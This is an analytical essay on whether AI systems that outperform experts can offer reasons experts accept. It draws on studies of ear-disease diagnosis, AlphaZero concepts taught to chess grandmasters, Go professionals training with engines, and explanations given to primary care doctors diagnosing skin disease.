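# Whether AI systems that outperform experts can give reasons experts accept

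## The problem: when the expert is the weaker judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make some professional judgments more accurately than the professionals trained to make them. They play better chess than grandmasters, classify certain medical images better than specialists, and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In most workplaces, a domain expert, meaning a professional trained in the relevant field, such as a radiologist or a mathematician, still decides whether to follow the AI's recommendation, which sometimes comes with reasons. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems give reasons, have long hoped that good reasons would help people tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. This is harder when the system is more accurate than the expert, because the expert has to work out when the system is wrong despite being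 wrong more often themselves.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured how doctors fare in that position. They trained an image-classifying neural network on 7,335 photographs of eardrums from a hospital in Seoul. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors then sorted 100 further photographs into three classes: chronic inflammation with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Working alone, the doctors were right in 64% of their 1,300 assessments, while the network was right on 95 of the 100 photographs. Three months later, the doctors assessed the same photographs again, this time seeing the network's label but no confidence score or explanation.

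In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the network's. The doctors switched to the network's label in 79.2% of those cases, and when they did, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected the label, they were right 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected the network's label more often than residents did.

| Group | Right alone | Right with AI | Accepted the label after first disagreeing | Right after rejecting it |
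|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 8 of 48 |

With the labels, the doctors together reached 90%, far above their earlier score but still five points below the network alone. Based on the published counts, at least 64 of the 104 labels the doctors rejected were right. By rejecting labels, professors avoided 11 errors and introduced at least 13, while junior residents avoided 8 and introduced at least 32.

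Every doctor read the photographs unaided first, so practice or memory may account for part of the gain, and three professors are a small sample. The same two otologists also labeled both the training and the test photographs, and Yi and colleagues dropped every image on which the two disagreed. The network was tested against the labels of the same people it had learned to match, so part of its lead over the professors may be agreement with those two otologists.

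### What experts want reasons for

Most obviously, experts can use an AI's reasons to catch its errors. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a smudge outside the lung, the radiologist has grounds to discard the diagnosis. Experts also need reasons because they have to answer for what they decide. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* points out that triage nurses remain responsible for judging how urgent a patient's case is. They may have to justify either accepting or overriding the AI's assessment, and the assessment alone gives them a poor justification for either.

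Experts also want to learn. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewees valued explanations most for complicated patients and for junior staff who are still learning, and expected to need explanations less as they grew familiar with a tool.

Not all experts demand reasons. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about the computer reading of heart traces, found that most of the clinicians had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer if its accuracy was high. One pointed out that experienced readers of heart traces also rely on instinct they can't put into words.

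### What can stand behind a recommendation

People often use the word "explanation" for anything that makes a recommendation more credible. It helps to separate four things.

An explanation, in the narrower sense, is anything presented with a recommendation that is meant to show why the system made it. A heat map colors the parts of an image that most influenced the system's output. A similar-cases explanation shows earlier cases that resemble the present one and have known answers. A chain-of-thought explanation is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes for its answer. Any of these is faithful if it shows what actually produced the recommendation, and a plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful.

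A certificate is evidence of correctness that a person or a program can check without understanding how the system found the result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. Once the AI draws the route, the user can check it in seconds by tracing it. A drawn route that runs into a wall, however, does not show that no other route exists. Computer-checked mathematical proofs are especially strong certificates.

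Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with individual decisions only so far as they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review can't confirm that the review is favorable, because the AI may have picked out the praise and missed the verdict. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental results and found five in which explanations clearly helped the human and the AI together do better than either one alone. In all five, the explanation let people check the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, and they already knew the results when they did.

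A system's record of being right can also support its recommendations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) defends this kind of support for computer simulations, arguing that a person may trust a result because the process behind it tends to yield true results, even without seeing how it works. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest conclusion one might draw, which is that if an adviser reliably outperforms you, its verdict should replace your own reasons entirely, because mixing them in risks making the result worse.

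Lange rejects that conclusion because the adviser may have missed something the user knows, users may come to think it infallible, and a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an opaque output has no reasons left to work from. Lange proposes instead that the user defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open whether experts can recognize those situations, and the ear doctors' record on rejected labels suggests that many cannot.

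The remaining possibility is for the system to teach the expert to reach the answer unaided, so that the expert doesn't have to take the system's word for it. Teaching requires much more of both the system and the expert, and it can work only where a person is able to carry out what the system has found.

### Acceptance that tracks the truth

An expert may accept a recommendation because it is good or only because it is polished. Warranted acceptance means that experts accept the AI's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Apparent acceptance means that experts trust the AI more, agree with it more or are more satisfied with it, but are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

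Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. To tell them apart, researchers need cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. They can then measure adherence, the share of cases in which the expert's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, separately for right and wrong advice, because a single overall figure would hide both errors.

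*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured people's reliance on AI against correct answers. In most of them, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could distinguish those it persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Many also asked participants how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so there is much less evidence about trained professionals.

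In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can turn cancerous. The doctors grew more confident when they were given AI assistance and less confident when it was taken away, but losing it did not lower their accuracy. They rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy, yet in 16% of decisions they ended up wrong with correct AI advice on the screen. When asked later why they had disregarded it, they often could say only that it "did not feel right."

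Fok and Weld object to judging each decision to rely on an AI by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is the better policy, and a person who does so has not made an error of judgment even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. The objection is fair for a single case, but we still need to compare outcomes over many cases to find out whether the expert's review improves on the AI alone.

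### How selective the expert has to be

Let the AI be right with probability *p*. Let the expert follow right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*, and let an expert who rejects wrong advice find the right answer with probability *r*. Assume that an expert who rejects right advice ends up wrong. The accuracy of the two together is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*r*.

The left-hand term covers the cases in which the AI was right and the expert followed it. The other covers the cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert both noticed and did better. The pair beats the AI alone only if this sum exceeds *p*, which means that

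(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*).

In words, the errors that the expert repairs must outnumber the errors that the expert introduces.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an expert accepts 30% of its wrong recommendations and finds the right answer in half of the cases where she rejects one. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors, of which the expert rejects 70 and corrects 35. To be right more often than the AI alone, she must reject fewer than 35 of its 900 right recommendations, so *a*, the share of right recommendations she accepts, must exceed about 0.961. If the AI is right 99% of the time and everything else stays the same, it makes 10 errors and the expert corrects three or four of them. She must then reject no more than three of the 990 right recommendations, so *a* must exceed about 0.996.

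The better the AI, the less an expert can gain by weighing its reasons instead of simply deferring to it. Even an expert who never rejected correct advice would gain 3.5 percentage points over the first AI and 0.35 over the second.

Warranted acceptance is not enough for an expert to beat the AI. An expert who follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice is good at telling them apart, but with an AI that is right 90% of the time, she reaches only 84.5% accuracy. Rising accuracy also does not prove that acceptance is warranted. Suppose an explanation moves an expert from following 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice to following 95% and 80%. Joint accuracy rises from 79.5% to 86.5% because she copies the AI, the better judge, more often, even though she has become much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

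The ear doctors fit the formula closely. They corrected between 33 and 38 of the 65 assessments the network got wrong, but to beat the network they would also have had to follow about 97% of its correct labels, and they followed about 92%.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the same condition in more general terms and apply it to seven sets of clinical data, several of which used simulated AI advice. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians were slightly more accurate, the pair did better than either alone. They call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their own counts are evidence of the opposite problem, too little reliance on the AI. Radiologists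 reading knee scans kept a wrong initial answer in 238 of the 284 cases where the AI's advice was right, but gave up a right one in only 21 of the 223 cases where the advice was wrong. Clinicians also leaned toward underreliance in the other three failures.

Other studies have found the same result, but they do not agree on the cause. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. This would be expected if explanations mostly encourage people to defer to the AI, but a correlation across such different experiments is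 not enough to show that they do.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. The raters were paid online workers rather than domain experts. When the AI was wrong, unaided groups of raters were right 36.7% of the time, while groups shown the AI's three leading answers with a short rationale for each were right 20.6% of the time. When the AI was right, the assisted groups did better than the unaided ones.

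### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula counts every rejection of correct advice as an error. This is right for a diagnosis with one correct answer but too harsh when several treatments are acceptable. It also weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. An expert who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth involving if she catches the most harmful errors.

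The calculation also holds *b* and *r* fixed while *p* rises, but people may learn to use an AI better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows in a formal model that if a person's use of an improving AI does not improve, the AI eventually outperforms the person it assists. *b* and *r* could equally change to the expert's disadvantage, since the errors that remain in a very good system may also be the ones people find hardest.

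A weaker expert can still improve on a stronger AI, mainly because overall accuracy is an average. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on some recognizable group of cases, where the expert could do better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that sending the AI's low-confidence cases to people who also saw relevant evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone. But this approach depends on knowing which cases to send. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination chosen after the fact, the results averaged slightly below those of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

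## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

Board games are a good test of whether a superhuman system can teach experts. Programs have outplayed the best humans for years, and an expert who has learned from one can show it by finding better moves.

The most famous move that experts failed to foresee comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. Almost all the commentators said no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that AlphaGo's engineers looked into the program and estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost that game and the match, four games to one,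 and said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative and not just a calculator of probabilities.

AlphaGo gave no reasons for move 37, so players had to work out why it was strong. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero systematically for ideas like the one behind move 37 and tried to teach them to people. They released an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

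### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns each possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The search then tries promising moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on, using the network's outputs to decide which branches to explore further. At the end, AlphaZero has one preferred line of play and many others that it explored and rated lower.

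The network processes a position through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. One late layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have.

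### From activations to puzzles

The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. Most weights are zero, so each concept depends on relatively few activations.

To find the weights, Schut and colleagues took a position, AlphaZero's preferred line of play from it, and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for weights *v* that score the preferred line at least as high at every step *t*:

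*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the worse line. They reversed the inequality for good plans that work by preventing something. They also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

Because there are thousands of activations and only a few comparisons, some set of weights will separate almost any two lines of play. Many of the directions found this way will therefore be meaningless, so the method depends heavily on how well later steps filter them out.

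Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo, the standard chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. A disagreement suggests that the best move depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

The researchers then checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students taught with a concept's examples improved significantly more, and 50 passes through a small set of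 examples improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The remaining concepts had to be new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted how many independent patterns of activation each set produced. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the human games produced 7,857 patterns and AlphaZero's produced 8,269, about 5% more. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set's patterns and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

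The novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters already know it. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to use it, or fail to notice when it applies.

Finally, Schut and colleagues searched for more positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They used those positions as the puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions. The method does not describe the concept in words.

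### Two of the positions

In one published position, Black's king is on f8 behind weakened defenses, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to White's back row (Qc1) and then regroups its pieces on the queenside, the half of the board away from the black king.

Qc1 looks wrong because it takes the pressure off the king and begins a slow plan that Black has time to prepare for. According to Schut and colleagues, however, only this plan preserves White's advantage. They describe the underlying concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A grandmaster who would have played Rxh5 sees the moves that AlphaZero would play but gets no argument against his own, so he has to work out for himself why the direct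 attack achieves less.

The reason behind another move is easier to see. For White's ninth move, a grandmaster chose Be3, which develops a bishop toward the center. AlphaZero first plays Bg5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

A few moves later, White lets Black capture the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, giving up nine points for six by the usual count. White still stands better if the pawn is on h6, because the black king is vulnerable, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7. Anyone who compares the two positions can see what the detour accomplished without commentary.

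The opponent can depart from a line of moves at any point, so the line alone does not prove that the plan works. A player who wants to be sure has to find an answer to each serious alternative. Grandmasters are unusually good at this checking, so they learn far more from AlphaZero's moves than a beginner would.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. The 2025 article does not name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess about the earlier version, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

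Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson, and the players were not told which ones shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

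| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

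Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result highly significant. But that error is too small for their own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still not luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure implies. Nearly half of the gain comes from one player, who started from zero.

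The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting," and described some of the moves as "something new" or "not natural." They also found the positions hard, and one said it was "not easy to understand what to do." Their performance on the new puzzles is better evidence of acceptance than their praise, which alone would show only apparent acceptance, since people can admire a move without being able to find the next one like it.

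Some of the comments explained AlphaZero's moves as well as praising them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. A grandmaster explained that the move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects the pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later advances a pawn to b4. These reasons came from the grandmaster, since AlphaZero supplied only moves. They are sensible, and another player could check them at the board, but nobody tested whether they match what led AlphaZero to choose the move.

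### Understanding or imitation

The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's answers. But they could have improved without learning any particular concept, for example by starting to look for strange quiet moves after seeing a dozen solutions full of them.

Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time and so are harder to influence in this way than weaker players. That may be true, but the study had no comparison group to confirm it. The experiment with student networks did include the right comparison, training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A group of grandmasters who studied random positions with AlphaZero's solutions would have shown whether the concepts mattered for people too.

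The test positions make it hard to rule out imitation. Every puzzle illustrated one of the concepts, so the test couldn't show whether players would apply a concept where it does not belong. A player who had learned the rule "reject the natural move" could have done well on these puzzles and then lost games by following it. Including positions where the natural move is best would have exposed players who relied on such a rule.

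*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt by noting that humans often know an idea and even notice it in a position, but reject it because they overlook a critical move later on. Players have long known about provoking a pawn advance and sacrificing a queen. The hard part of the Bg5 puzzle is seeing, several moves ahead, that a pawn on h6 makes the sacrifice work. If most of the puzzles are like this, AlphaZero's advantage lies largely in calculation, which a set of examples can't pass on.

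The improvement is some evidence against this view, because a few dozen puzzles are unlikely to have made world champions better at calculating. But the champions may have learned which moves are worth calculating. That would be a real gain, and much of what people call chess understanding is probably of this kind. Such learning is also hard to distinguish from a general habit of looking for odd moves.

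Schut and colleagues suggest that human players form fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely, gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. This explanation fits the examples well, but it also means that the new concepts are mostly new combinations of old ones. The researchers concede that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. They mapped how one concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are far too general to help a player decide when to play Bg5.

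An expert can learn this way without taking the system's answers on trust, but the conditions are demanding. The system's knowledge has to show up in many separate examples, somebody has to be able to tell good answers from bad, and the student must already be close to understanding. Schut and colleagues recruited champions because they suspected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn these ideas, and they think other groups might need a different kind of teaching. Players in the study saw only the lines they were given, and the researchers suggest also letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them.

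The study is, by its own description, a proof of concept, and there seem to be few follow-ups that teach people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. They measured how far the network's concepts overlap with human ones and did not try to teach anyone the rest. If other strong systems are similar, the layers closest to the final decision will be the hardest to put into human terms, which is a reason to teach by example. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* points out that researchers also compare pairs of examples to find concepts in language models' internal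 activity.

### Go players who learn from engines

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale, without researchers selecting concepts for them. Strong engines became freely available in 2017, and many professionals now train daily with one called KataGo. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time.

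It is less clear how much this study has improved their play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues rated 5.8 million moves from human games for quality and novelty, in a study covered by Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. They concluded that professionals make better decisions than they did before superhuman engines, and linked this to the players' greater willingness to try new moves. But TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, thinks the same data show that AI has had a minimal effect on how well people play (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*).

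Because an engine measures the quality of play, a player who memorizes the opening the engine rates highest will score higher without necessarily understanding the opening any better. The player may benefit from stronger moves, but memorization only helps while the game follows a familiar path. Later, nearly every position is new and the player has to use judgment.

The retired Go player Lee Sedol believes the gains from studying AI are large. Jang Min-kwon (장민권, 2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people improve quickly this way. Lee is well placed to judge, but one player's view of a younger champion can't establish how much of the gap is due to the engines and how much to the champion's talent.

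Players' accounts of their own learning suggest that they often improve without finding reasons. Michelle Kim interviewed several of them for MIT Technology Review, and members of the forum TalkChess quoted her article at length in a thread started by Matovic (2026). One top professional told her that the AI seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension," and that learning from it meant developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, said that even leading players had not yet worked out the general principles behind the AI's moves. Lee was less enthusiastic here, saying that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key was no longer art.

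A player whose intuition leads to good moves in new positions has learned something, even without understanding the reasons for them. But that player can explain little to a student who asks why, and cannot easily tell when the intuition has stopped working.

One commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that engines don't communicate away from the board and that their enormous strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. A human teacher can guess what a student was thinking and respond to it, while an engine offers a better move and a numerical evaluation. Players still learn a lot from these evaluations. According to Kim's article, AI has narrowed the gap between professionals by helping everyone perfect their openings and has greatly improved the training available to women, who had long been at a disadvantage in the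 game.

Even the best of these students remain much weaker than the program that taught them. An interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* estimates that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals after giving them a two-stone head start, worth about 18 or 19 points. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won a three-game match against KataGo two games to one with the same head start. Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* that he had five hours for each game and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

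Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo largely by keeping the games simple. After a heavy defeat in the first game, he opened the second with a long standard sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, adds that human players generally do best to avoid fights with an AI. When an AI starts a fight or leaves a group of its stones undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a good continuation, and this affects the opponent's nerves and strategy. Players have learned to treat such moves as evidence that a reason exists, even when they can't find it.

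## Doctors shown a diagnosis with and without reasons

A doctor reading an AI's diagnosis has to accept or reject it using only the patient's case and whatever the AI supplies, whereas a Go player who copies an engine's move will usually learn later in the game whether it worked. Two randomized experiments published in 2026 gave some doctors little more than an AI's diagnosis and others a diagnosis with reasons. In both, the AI alone was right more often than the doctors, whatever they were shown. Radiologists diagnosing from scans improved most when a language model wrote out reasons, but primary care doctors diagnosing skin disease improved least when given such reasons.

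### Skin disease in primary care

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026 under a different title. The universities' summaries of the published version match the preprint where they overlap. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same percentages for a separate group of lay people, and Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the same best and worst kinds of help for doctors. Neither gives accuracy figures for the doctors, so the figures below come from the preprint.

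Each doctor viewed 12 photographs and typed up to three diagnoses for each, in order of preference, aided by an autocomplete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The doctors had no patient histories and could not examine the patients.

An image-classifying network supplied the AI's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the network would be right on about 79% of them. On its full test data, it averaged only 48% across the four main diseases. Its lead over the doctors in the experiment is therefore partly due to this selection, though even 48% is far above what the doctors achieved alone.

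Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to one of four displays:

- the network's diagnosis with a confidence score and no explanation;
- a heat map laid over the photograph;
- three similar photographs from the training data;
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that takes both images and text.

Xu and colleagues sent GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis in a few bullet points, listing only criteria it was certain of. The justification could be persuasive or even medically sound, but it could not be a faithful explanation, because GPT-4V had no access to what had led the network to its answer.

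Some doctors diagnosed each photograph without the AI and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's output from the start, so the before-and-after comparison uses only the first group.

These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases unaided and in about 33% with the AI's help, a gain of 21.5 percentage points. The table shows the gain for each display, adjusted for differences between the doctors.

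| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Gain when only the first choice counts | Gain when any of three choices counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| Written explanation | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

On first choices, doctors shown the written explanation did 8.1 points worse than those shown only the prediction. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). The experiment combined four displays with two orders of judgment, and each of the eight conditions had only 19 doctors on average, too few to rank the displays reliably. The best display also depends on the measure, as heat maps do best when any of the three choices counts. The results do make it unlikely that written reasons of this kind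 greatly help doctors like these.

### Resisting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Wrong predictions changed the doctors' accuracy by at most about two points, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's mistakes. In Zewe's article, Xu credits the doctors' training, which gives them a diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's and so helps them catch bad explanations.

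Relying on their training alone, however, the doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would look unaffected, because she was wrong both times. Xu and colleagues measured resistance by accuracy, but measuring it would require knowing how often doctors switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctors' low accuracy also means that their training was a poor standard for checking the AI on these photographs.

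The doctors also did not use most of the AI's correct diagnoses. If the AI was right in 79% of cases and the doctors' first choice was right in 33%, they put the AI's diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where it was right. Copying the AI would have more than doubled their accuracy. In the joint-accuracy formula, they gave up far more correct answers than they could have gained by catching the AI's errors.

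This is a little harsh on the doctors. With the AI's help, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers in about 60% of cases, which means they listed up to three-quarters of the AI's right diagnoses. They apparently often kept their own idea first and added the AI's below it. In a clinic, a diagnosis listed second may still get the patient the right test. Doctors who suspected that the network was less reliable than it looked would also have had a point, given its performance on the full test data.

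Xu and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 623 lay people, who judged whether a photograph showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Written explanations increased both the benefit of correct AI predictions and the harm of wrong ones. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 without, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without.

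Differences between the tasks could help explain the contrast, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' training. The lay people started from 69.7%, so wrong advice had plenty of room to do harm. They also had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was left with the right one, while a doctor who did so still had hundreds of diseases to choose from.

A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered incorrectly in every case the AI got wrong. They found that the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors, and that deferential doctors had been much less accurate than other doctors before seeing any advice.

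A doctor could be labelled deferential without deferring to the AI. Each doctor saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of those cases almost three times in four, and so count as deferential. The least skilled people may well defer the most, but this measure would produce that finding even if they didn't, because weaker diagnosticians are more likely to miss all of those cases whether or not the AI influences them.

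### Heat maps and similar photographs

Heat maps are a standard form of explanation in this field. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that used explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used images to explain the output, most often with Grad-CAM, the heat-map method Xu and colleagues used.

A heat map can show that the network relied on a ruler or a patch of healthy skin. If it highlights the rash, though, it does not show which features of the rash pointed to Lyme disease rather than eczema. When one rash fills the photograph, there is not much else to highlight, so heat maps can usually add little.

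Doctors learn to recognize skin disease from examples, so similar photographs look more useful. But the ones Xu and colleagues showed could support the AI's answer and hardly ever count against it, because they all carried the same label as the network's prediction. If the network wrongly diagnosed eczema, the doctor saw three cases of eczema that resembled the patient's rash. She saw no near matches with a different diagnosis, which would have shown her that the case was doubtful.

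No display made these doctors significantly more accurate than the others did. Three dermatologists also rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right and they had rated the explanation highly, heat maps beat written text by 60 points (interval 29 to 91). It is hard to draw much from this result, because the gap is implausibly large and the accompanying commentary describes the heat maps as doing worse in one place and better in another.

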